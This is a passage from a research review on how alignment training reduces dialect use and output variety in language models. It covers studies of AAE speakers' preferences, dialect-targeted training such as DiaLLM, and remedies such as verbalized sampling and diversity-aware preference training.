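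Neither experiment tested replies to someone who had written in AAE. The users' lines in Finch and colleagues' conversations were in standard English, as were the questions about the videos. The results are therefore good evidence against a chatbot that uses AAE unprompted because it assumes the user is Black, but weaker evidence against one that uses AAE to answer a user who has written in it.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans what they would want the system to do in seven situations. The most popular answers were to always use standard English or to give users a setting to switch. Standard English was the favourite for completing emails, while automatically matching the user's dialect was more acceptable in text messages.

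Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate passages of AAE that people or models had continued. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews scored 1.18 for containing AAE features, against 0.18 for what the speakers had actually said. Raters generally disagreed that the interview continuations were mocking, but slightly agreed that Llama 3's continuations of tweets were. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as human speech, though they note that the higher feature score could also mean GPT-4o mini exaggerated the dialect. The models had real AAE in their prompts to copy, which may be why they did better here than when Fleisig and colleagues simply asked for the user's style.

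### Being understood and being left uncorrected

A speaker may want a model to understand their dialect, to reply in it, or to keep it when editing their writing. The evidence is clearest on understanding.

Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 AAE speakers in 2021, mostly about voice assistants, for *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*. Many switched to standard English to get a device to work. One said, "You have to alter your voice to make it more white sounding." Another stopped talking to their Google Home and let their daughter do it. A researcher who interviewed Black patients had to correct the automatic transcripts by hand. Cunningham and colleagues call this invisible labour, because error rates do not measure the effort people make to avoid errors.

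The problem has not gone away. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) covers speech recognition in four US communities and reports that African American and Native American speakers were the most aware of having to switch how they spoke. Some speakers talked about giving up technology that did not meet their expectations. Written chatbots don't have to recognise an accent, but even recent ones answer questions written in AAE less accurately. Understanding dialects better would help people whatever language they want the reply in, and none of the speakers in these studies argued against it.

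Some people also want tools to leave their writing alone, although this depends on the setting and the evidence comes from small interview studies. One of Cunningham and colleagues' participants asked why the writing tool Grammarly treated AAE as a typo, saying "I meant what I said." Another switched off autocorrect for text messages but loved it for work emails. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants found it hurtful and alienating when the tools failed to recognise common Black names and expressions, but many valued help with sounding professional. A writing tool could satisfy both wishes by asking whether the user wants standard English before changing dialect grammar.

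### Arguments over replying in dialect

The case for replying in dialect starts from equal treatment, since people who write in SAE already get replies in their own variety without asking. If every machine answers in SAE, people may come to accept it as the only correct English. One of Cunningham and colleagues' participants described "a subconscious acceptance of what is proper". Painter and colleagues argue more modestly that not every speaker needs a reply in their own variety, but all of them "should have the option".

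One objection is that models caricature dialects, as native speakers said of GPT-4's imitations. Better training might fix that, but it would not answer the deeper objection that a dialect signals membership of a community and a model does not belong to that community. *Not Like Us, Hunty* suggests that this is why some AAE speakers found the agent disrespectful. Many people learn AAE from their family and, because schools and employers have punished its use, keep it for people they trust. They may not trust a company's chatbot in that way, even if it uses AAE correctly.

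Automatic matching also requires a guess about the user. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, participants were uncomfortable when a tool produced AAE because it seemed to make assumptions about them and they wondered where those assumptions came from.

Others defend standard replies on practical grounds. Participants in the video experiment often described the SAE agent as clearer and more professional. This preference may come from stigma, as the comment about "proper English" suggests, or from habit. Finch and colleagues think that people expect SAE because technology has always used it, and that more exposure to other varieties could change their minds. Nobody has tested this. Even if it is true, overriding what AAE speakers say they want would be an odd way to remedy a lack of respect for them.

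A setting that users control avoids most of these problems. The model doesn't have to guess the user's race, people can keep standard English for formal tasks, and the setting fits the survey answers better than a rule of always or never using the dialect. It would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never use AAE, and it helps little if the model writes the dialect badly.

### Training models to write in dialect

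In July 2026 Painter and colleagues released DiaLLM, a set of models trained to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English. They first continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English. The text came from the International Corpus of English, and much of it was fairly formal.

They then took a set of ordinary chatbot answers that raters had preferred and used software to convert them into each of the three varieties. This gave between 11,800 and 18,400 examples per variety. In the "explicit" version of the training, the models went through SFT on the converted answers for one variety. After that came one of three methods:

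- DPO used pairs of the same answer in dialect and in standard English, with the dialect version preferred.
- GRPO had the model write four answers to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more likely.
- GSPO did the same, but weighted each answer as a whole instead of token by token.

An "implicit" version used standard English answers for SFT and brought in all three varieties together only at the last stage.

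GRPO and GSPO need a score for each answer. Painter and colleagues used

R = 0.8 × D + 0.1 × M₁ + 0.1 × M₂

where D measures dialect, and M₁ and M₂ measure how closely the answer keeps the meaning of a reference answer. M₁ comes from COMET, a tool for judging translations, and M₂ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The researchers put all three on a common scale before adding them up. The dialect part is

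D = log(1 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Each p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer contains a particular dialect feature, such as "me" for "my". The list has 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian. If two features have a probability of 1 and the rest have 0, D is log 3, or 1.10. A third feature raises it to 1.39 and a fourth to 1.61, so each extra feature adds less to D. The formula has no term for how natural the answer sounds.

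### What the judges heard

The researchers gave the models 25 casual questions, such as what makes a good comfort meal. Six people, two for each variety, compared the Llama models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows how often they found the first version more dialectal, excluding ties. The last row gives the method judges most often picked as the most dialectal of the three.

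| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect SFT against standard SFT | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| Explicit GRPO against implicit GRPO | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| Explicit GRPO against dialect SFT alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |
| Most dialectal method | GSPO (36%) | DPO (50%) | DPO (52%) |

Dialect SFT had a clear effect for Indian and Northern British English, but not for Australian. Judges could not reliably detect any further effect from GRPO, and they called more than a third of the pairs in that comparison a tie.

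The ranking of the three methods is shaky. When judges had to pick one of three answers, the two Indian English judges agreed on only 12% of the questions. Some of the published agreement figures must also be wrong. In the first comparison, which had 25 questions, the same two judges chose the dialect SFT answer about 36 times in total, so both must have chosen it for at least 11 questions, or 44%, but the paper reports 28% agreement. The judges also rated how dialectal the answers sounded, not whether they would want to receive them.

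A classifier trained to recognise national varieties showed the same pattern for Indian English, identifying 52% of Qwen's answers as Indian after SFT, 76% after DPO and 36% after GRPO. For Australian English, it recognised 76% to 92% of each model's answers. However, it also labelled more than 80% of the Northern British answers as Australian, so "Australian" may have been its default label for this kind of text.

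These results show that alignment training can add dialect as well as remove it. Most of the addition came from SFT. In a separate count of Indian English markers, the models used almost none after the extra pretraining, many more after dialect SFT, and somewhat more or fewer after the final stage. This agrees with Kou and colleagues' finding that preference pairs alone do little for a model that hardly uses the dialect already. It is unclear whether the extra pretraining on 20 million tokens helped the models write in dialect, because every run included it.

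### Why benchmarks missed the change

The final training stage hardly changed the explicit models' scores on most tests of dialect understanding. For example, the Australian version of Llama scored 87.3 at identifying the sentiment of Australian texts after SFT, and between 87.2 and 87.4 after each of the three methods. These tests ask a model to choose a label for a text, so a model can learn to write "me core values" without getting better or worse at telling a happy review from an angry one.

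Alignment changed some of the implicit models' benchmark scores substantially, although Painter and colleagues conclude that it moves benchmarks only marginally. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, DPO raised Qwen's score from 53.7 to 74.2 and GRPO lowered Llama's from 45.6 to 30.7. Painter and colleagues do not establish why these scores changed.

### Why more reward did not mean more dialect

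GRPO earned the highest dialect reward in all three explicit model families. But when Painter and colleagues counted dialect words, spellings and grammar with a separate set of rules, Llama and Qwen used the fewest after GRPO. Qwen's rate fell from 2.34 per thousand tokens after SFT to 0.87. (The introduction to the paper extends this to all three families, but Gemma used fewest after GSPO.)

They attribute this to the list of features, which came from eWAVE. That database records the features linguists have found in a variety, but not which of them make someone sound as if they come from Leeds or Delhi. Many of the features occur in several varieties, and some are rare in the kind of conversation the prompts elicited. Training can therefore reward a model for using features that listeners do not associate with the dialect.

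The reward figures suggest two further reasons. First, GRPO raised Llama's average D only from 1.54 to 1.60, equivalent to going from 3.7 features detected with certainty to 3.9, a change judges would be unlikely to notice. Second, the classifier seems to find dialect where there is little. After SFT on standard English answers, the implicit Llama had an average D of 2.89, equivalent to about 17 of the 135 features on the full list, although the separate count found almost no markers at that stage. The classifier was trained on sentences that software had converted into dialect, so GRPO may have taught the model wording that resembled those sentences but wasn't recognisable dialect.

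Counting dialect features misses the overall tone of the sample answers. When asked for the best advice it had received, the Northern British Qwen wrote about decisions that "align with me core values". Using "me" for "my" is a genuine northern feature, but the words around it still sound like a corporate chatbot. An Indian English answer began "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating" and continued in the same careful tone.

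When judges compared GRPO with SFT alone, the answers they found more dialectal tended to have more contractions, such as "it's". Contractions are part of informal English everywhere, so some of what people hear as dialect may be an informal style that the reward never measured.

### Dialogue data with separate rules for the model

To build their dialogue data, Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to rate how common each dialect feature is in their variety today and, separately, whether a model should use it. In some varieties, the linguists rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features listed in eWAVE for use by a model. For example, they all agreed that "like" in "I am, like, really tired" is common in speech but that a model should avoid it.

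The conversations therefore use one set of grammatical rules for the user and another for the model, along with local vocabulary and spelling. The ratings also set how often a rule applies. A feature that nearly everyone uses always applies, while one that competes with a standard form, such as British "ring" for "call", has a 60% chance of being selected for a conversation.

In one Irish example, an earlier method based on eWAVE and a language model turned a question about tidying a linen closet into one that began "Thou have any tips". Irish annotators called "thou" archaic. Oh and colleagues' version used "hot press", the usual Irish term for the closet, and kept most of the grammar standard. Across all varieties, annotators found the new conversations more natural than those from earlier methods in 98.8% of comparisons.

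Training on this data also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at identifying varieties in real text from the International Corpus of English, from 38.9% to 58.3%. A model that relied on this ability to choose a dialect would still pick the wrong one for about four texts in ten, so it would do better to let the user choose.

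## How can variety be restored?

Some of the lost variety is easy to recover. Asking a chat model for several answers at once makes them more varied without further training, and changing the preference training or the training examples can recover more. But researchers have tested these general remedies mostly on stories, names and survey answers, with a few tests on tone and none on a minority dialect.

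### Why a higher temperature helps so little

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to try to restore variety, but it works badly. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found two reasons in the next-token probabilities of 14 models. The models put most of the probability on a few good continuations, and the remaining good ones are ranked far lower, mixed with nonsense. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities across all continuations, so much of the probability moves to the nonsense.

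Discarding the lowest-ranked continuations doesn't solve this, because a strict cut-off removes good ones and a loose cut-off lets bad ones in. The losses also compound as the text gets longer. If a cut-off removes 5% of the good options at each of 50 steps, only about 8% of the good texts are still possible. Larger models ranked good continuations only slightly better than smaller ones did.

### Asking for several answers at once

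Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to get around typicality bias. The method puts an instruction before the user's request and leaves the request unchanged. The instruction tells the model to write five responses to each request, give each one a probability, and sample at random from the full distribution. A variant tells the model to write only responses with a probability below 0.10.

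Verbalized sampling asks a model for a distribution of replies instead of a single reply. The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, so it answers "tell me a joke" with one familiar joke but answers a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied set. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye," ordinary prompting produced three versions in which a woman called Elara vanishes from her partner's home. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's curt email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

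Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

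For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

Asking for probabilities may not help on questions with many correct answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the valid answers GPT-4o found when it could give up to 100. GPT-4o found 92.8% when asked only for all the answers, 87.2% when also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3%.

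Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the base model's variety survives in Tülu 3 70B. After DPO, the diversity of its poems was 24% of the base model's with ordinary prompting and 67% with verbalized sampling. This is good evidence that much of the variety, though not all of it, can be recovered after alignment training. Springer and colleagues tried two related methods, brainstorming before writing and asking for several stories together, but tuned models still wrote much less varied stories than base models.

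The main drawback is that smaller models wrote somewhat worse when they had to produce five answers with probabilities. Larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. They also found that combining their method with temperature adjustment gave a better balance of variety and quality than either alone.

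The tests of verbalized sampling did not cover dialect or the range of emotion. The closest test simulated people deciding whether to give to charity. Verbalized sampling made the donations and the variety of wording more like those of real people, but the simulated donors still wrote more complex English than real ones.

### Describing what the model cannot sample

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, offer another reason why asking for a distribution helps. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

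Raising the temperature could not fix this bias. In some of the tests, the model gave its top option about a million times the probability of the second (a gap of 14 nats). Getting a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Naming the bias in the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help much either.

A test on 100 opinion survey questions is more convincing than the description test, where the prompt had already stated the percentages. Jang and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer as 100 invented people and added up the answers. The result differed from the real survey by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model estimated the percentages directly, the difference was 0.22. It might have memorized some published results, but that would not explain why it didn't use them when answering as the invented people.

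OLMo-2's outputs moved further from the requested distribution at each stage of alignment training. The average distance was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after direct preference optimization and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Extra pretraining on code did not increase the distance in Qwen2.5, so more training alone does not explain the increase.

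For language, this suggests that a model could accurately estimate how often people in a community write a certain way and still never write that way itself. Nobody has tested this for a dialect. Verbalized sampling would help only if the dialect appeared in the listed answers, because an accurate percentage doesn't give the user a reply in that dialect.

### Choosing different winners in preference training

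Other remedies change what the model learns to prefer. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues keep the DPO algorithm and change only how they select the pairs:

1. Sample many answers to a prompt from the model, 100 in their story experiment.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Put answers with scores near the top of the range in a "chosen" group and those near the bottom in a "rejected" group. A setting called ρ determines how wide these groups are.
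4. From the chosen group, take the most unusual answer, for example the one the model was least likely to write.
5. From the rejected group, take the least unusual answer.
6. Train with DPO on this pair.

Suppose a model writes five answers and ρ is 30%. The scores run from 0.10 to 0.20, so the chosen group starts at 0.17 and the rejected group ends at 0.13.

| Answer | Reward | How likely the model was to write it | Standard DPO | Diverse version |
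|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | Very likely | Preferred | |
| B | 0.18 | Unlikely | | Preferred |
| C | 0.15 | Likely | | |
| D | 0.12 | Very likely | | Rejected |
| E | 0.10 | Unlikely | Rejected | |

Standard DPO would make the common answer A even more common. The diverse version promotes B, which is nearly as good, and discourages the model from repeating D.

The gains were large for short outputs. When Llama-3.1-8B invented people with a name, a birthplace and a job, 54% of these details were unique after the diverse training, compared with 24% before it and 9% after standard DPO, with almost no change in quality. (The abstract calls this "45.6% more diverse", but the figure is the difference in percentage points. The ratio is more than six to one.)

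The abstract also gives a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, but this was measured on lists of five keywords for a story, and their quality was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, those written from the more diverse keywords had 15% more distinct words than those written from the DPO keywords and scored about 2% lower on quality.

Lanchantin and colleagues did not test dialect or emotion. If a model rarely uses a dialect, even 100 samples may contain no reply in that dialect. If one did appear and scored well with the reward model, it would probably be chosen because it is so unusual.

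Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, instead train on stories that people posted on Reddit. For each pair of preferred and rejected stories, they multiply the DPO loss by the preferred story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. The model therefore learns more from good stories that are unlike the rest. The news site The Decoder, in *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, reports 23% more diverse texts with a 5% drop in quality. Chung and colleagues report more diversity in both style and meaning, and say that their best model was about as diverse as the human stories.

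Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) got much worse results when they reran this method on their own data for *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. People rated the stories' quality at 1.8 out of 5, and an AI judge considered only 2% of the stories complete. This shows that the method can fail badly. It doesn't refute the original result, because the team was comparing the method with its own and may not have found the best settings for it.

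### Rewarding variety in tone

Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly by scoring a group of answers together. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) combine a reward for quality with one for differences in meaning, a method they call DQO.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's method, DivLM, rewards variety in genre, style, tone and names. For example, a story gets a higher score if its tone is under-represented among ten stories written for the same prompt. If eight of the ten are sombre and two are humorous, each sombre story gets 0.33 for tone and each humorous one 0.83. Variety counts only if a story passes at least two of three quality checks.

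Before this stage, they train the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction. They then add 60% of the difference in parameters between the original base and chat models, so that the fiction-trained model follows instructions. Adding a larger share makes the model more reliable but less varied.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The tones are humorous, sombre and neutral, and the styles are descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy. Coverage is the average share of these categories that appears in ten stories.

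| Training | Cosine distance | Tone coverage | Style coverage | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.125 | 60% | 54% | 0.92 |
| DQO | 0.135 | 57% | 54% | 0.98 |
| DivLM with a reward for cosine distance only | 0.230 | 62% | 54% | 0.96 |
| Chung and colleagues' method | 0.236 | 85% | 66% | 0.53 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 83% | 80% | 0.99 |

Rewarding distance in meaning nearly doubled that distance but hardly changed the range of tone or style. A developer who tracked only embeddings would think variety had mostly been restored. The reward apparently has to include tone to widen the range of tone.

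An AI judge supplied both the training reward and most of these scores, so the model could have learned to produce text that this judge scores highly. But human raters also found DivLM more diverse, giving it 3.9 out of 5 and DQO 2.8, and rated the two equal in quality. The gain in tone was smaller for Gemma-2-9B, from 66% to 74%, and the fiction training alone had already raised it to 76%.

This is the best evidence that training can restore some emotional range, but three tones are a crude measure. The reward also favours equal shares of each tone whatever the prompt, even for a eulogy, where a comic tone would be inappropriate. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, found that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training that was meant to preserve diversity.

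DivLM has not been tried on dialect either. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos screened the fiction for toxicity, which might work against dialect because such filters often flag it by mistake.

### More varied examples and raters

Another option is to make the SFT examples more varied. Karouzos and colleagues found some of the steepest losses on questions about contested values, where variety of opinion matters. On these questions, the Think version of Olmo 3, which learned from only two teacher models, lost 78% of its semantic diversity. In *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026), the novelty of a model's writing rose steadily as the number of genres in its training examples increased from zero to 13.

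Choosing training examples for their creativity can also help. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with *CreativeInstruct* (2026) raised its effective number of different answers, based on n-grams, from 4.9 to 6.6. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 2,000 brought no further gain, so variety seems to depend more on what the examples contain than on how many there are. These results cover variety in wording and don't show whether tone or dialect also became more varied.

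Recruiting raters from more groups is a popular proposal, but there is little direct evidence for it. Its effect depends on how developers use the ratings. If they average them, more diverse raters can change which style the model favours without giving each group the style it wants. In the earlier example of raters who disagree about a dialect reply, dialect speakers made up 10% of the raters, and the ideal trained model used dialect about 3% of the time. If they made up 20%, the average preference would be even, and training would not change how often the model uses dialect. At 30%, the average would favour dialect, and the ideal model would use it in 65% of its replies to everyone, including people who prefer standard English.

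### Matching a human distribution

A more exact approach is to train the model to give each answer as often as people do. Skobelev and colleagues, whose fine-tuning on survey answers and programs brought variety close to the human level, also proved a limit on how far it can be off:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL

C is the probability that two answers to the same question match, and KL is the divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If KL is 0.01, the human and model values of C differ by at most 0.1. This guarantee is useful for short answers but not for long texts, where small errors add up. An error of 0.01 per token gives a KL of 2 over 200 tokens. The limit on the difference is then 1.4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

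Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model directly on the percentages from opinion surveys. The loss for each question is

−Σ P(answer) log Q(answer)

where P is the share of people who gave an answer and Q is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two match. On new questions, the average error fell to 0.13, from 0.22 for the original model. Choosing the best single temperature reduced it only to 0.17. Temperature helps more here than in stories because every option on a survey is a valid answer.

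Training a copy of the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud* made it better at guessing what people would say, but it lost its creative ability. It still gave no answer that matched a human one on 20% of the new questions from the game, down from about 30%.

Neither study covered dialect or emotion. To match the human distribution of dialect, developers would first need to know how people reply to messages in a given dialect. They would need many replies to each message, because one reply per message shows little about how much replies vary.

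### Closer to a group's average, but less varied

A model trained to resemble a group can become less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models on answers to the World Values Survey from 14 countries. The models then answered as people of a given country, age, sex, education and other traits. Fine-tuning raised every model's agreement with the real respondents, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

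Diversity fell sharply after fine-tuning. This measure, which is how much the answers for people from different countries differ, was 37.9 for real people and between 17.5 and 31.2 for the original models. After fine-tuning, it was below 11 for all six models and 0.5 for one version of Gemma-2.

Agreement can rise while variety falls, because a model can raise its agreement by always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of a group answers yes and the rest answer no, a model that says yes 60% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen member 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always says yes agrees 60% of the time. The fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than people did.

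This seems to contradict Skobelev and colleagues, who used the same survey and brought variety close to the human level. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since *Aligned but Flattened* used only 20 respondents per country and one pass through the data. The measures also differ, as one compares repeated answers to the same question and the other compares answers given for people from different countries. The collapse is therefore not inevitable, but it can occur even when the agreement score is higher.

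Similarly, a model could match the average rate of AAE dialect features while writing the same way to every speaker.

### When variety is unwanted

Jain and colleagues warn that a model pushed to vary its replies to a factual question could misrepresent history. In their remedy, the model first sorts the request into one of their eight types, then receives an instruction that defines useful variety for that type. For a mathematics problem, they tell the model that there is a single correct answer and ask for different methods. For creative writing, they ask for changes in tone, genre, point of view and structure.

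This increased meaningful variety where users would want it and kept factual answers consistent. Jain and colleagues also argue that the supposed trade-off between variety and quality may come from measuring both the same way for every task.

Their scheme does not cover dialect, which depends on the user more than on the task. The largest Spanish-speaking country is the same for everyone, but a model could give the answer in Singlish to a user who has asked for that dialect.

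### What to measure before and after a change

Li and colleagues point out that studies of creative writing usually compare a base model with a single finished one. Developers can locate a loss more precisely by testing after each training stage under the same conditions. The tests should cover at least these points:

- How much do acceptable answers to the same request differ in meaning, wording and style? Factual answers should stay consistent.
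- How much anger, humour, sadness and warmth do the answers contain compared with human writing for the same task, and does this change with the user's message?
- When two messages differ only in dialect, how do the replies differ in dialect features, helpfulness and refusals?
- How well can the model write in the dialect when a user asks for it, according to native speakers?

Most of the remedies were tested only on the first point. There is no evidence that verbalized sampling, diverse pair selection, deviation weights, group rewards or distribution matching help with AAE, Singlish or any other minority dialect. The training that has increased a model's use of dialect, such as DiaLLM and Kou and colleagues' extra preference pairs, used examples in that dialect. Verbalized sampling would be the easiest of the other remedies to test on dialect, because it needs only a new prompt, a set of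 messages from dialect speakers, and native speakers to judge the replies.
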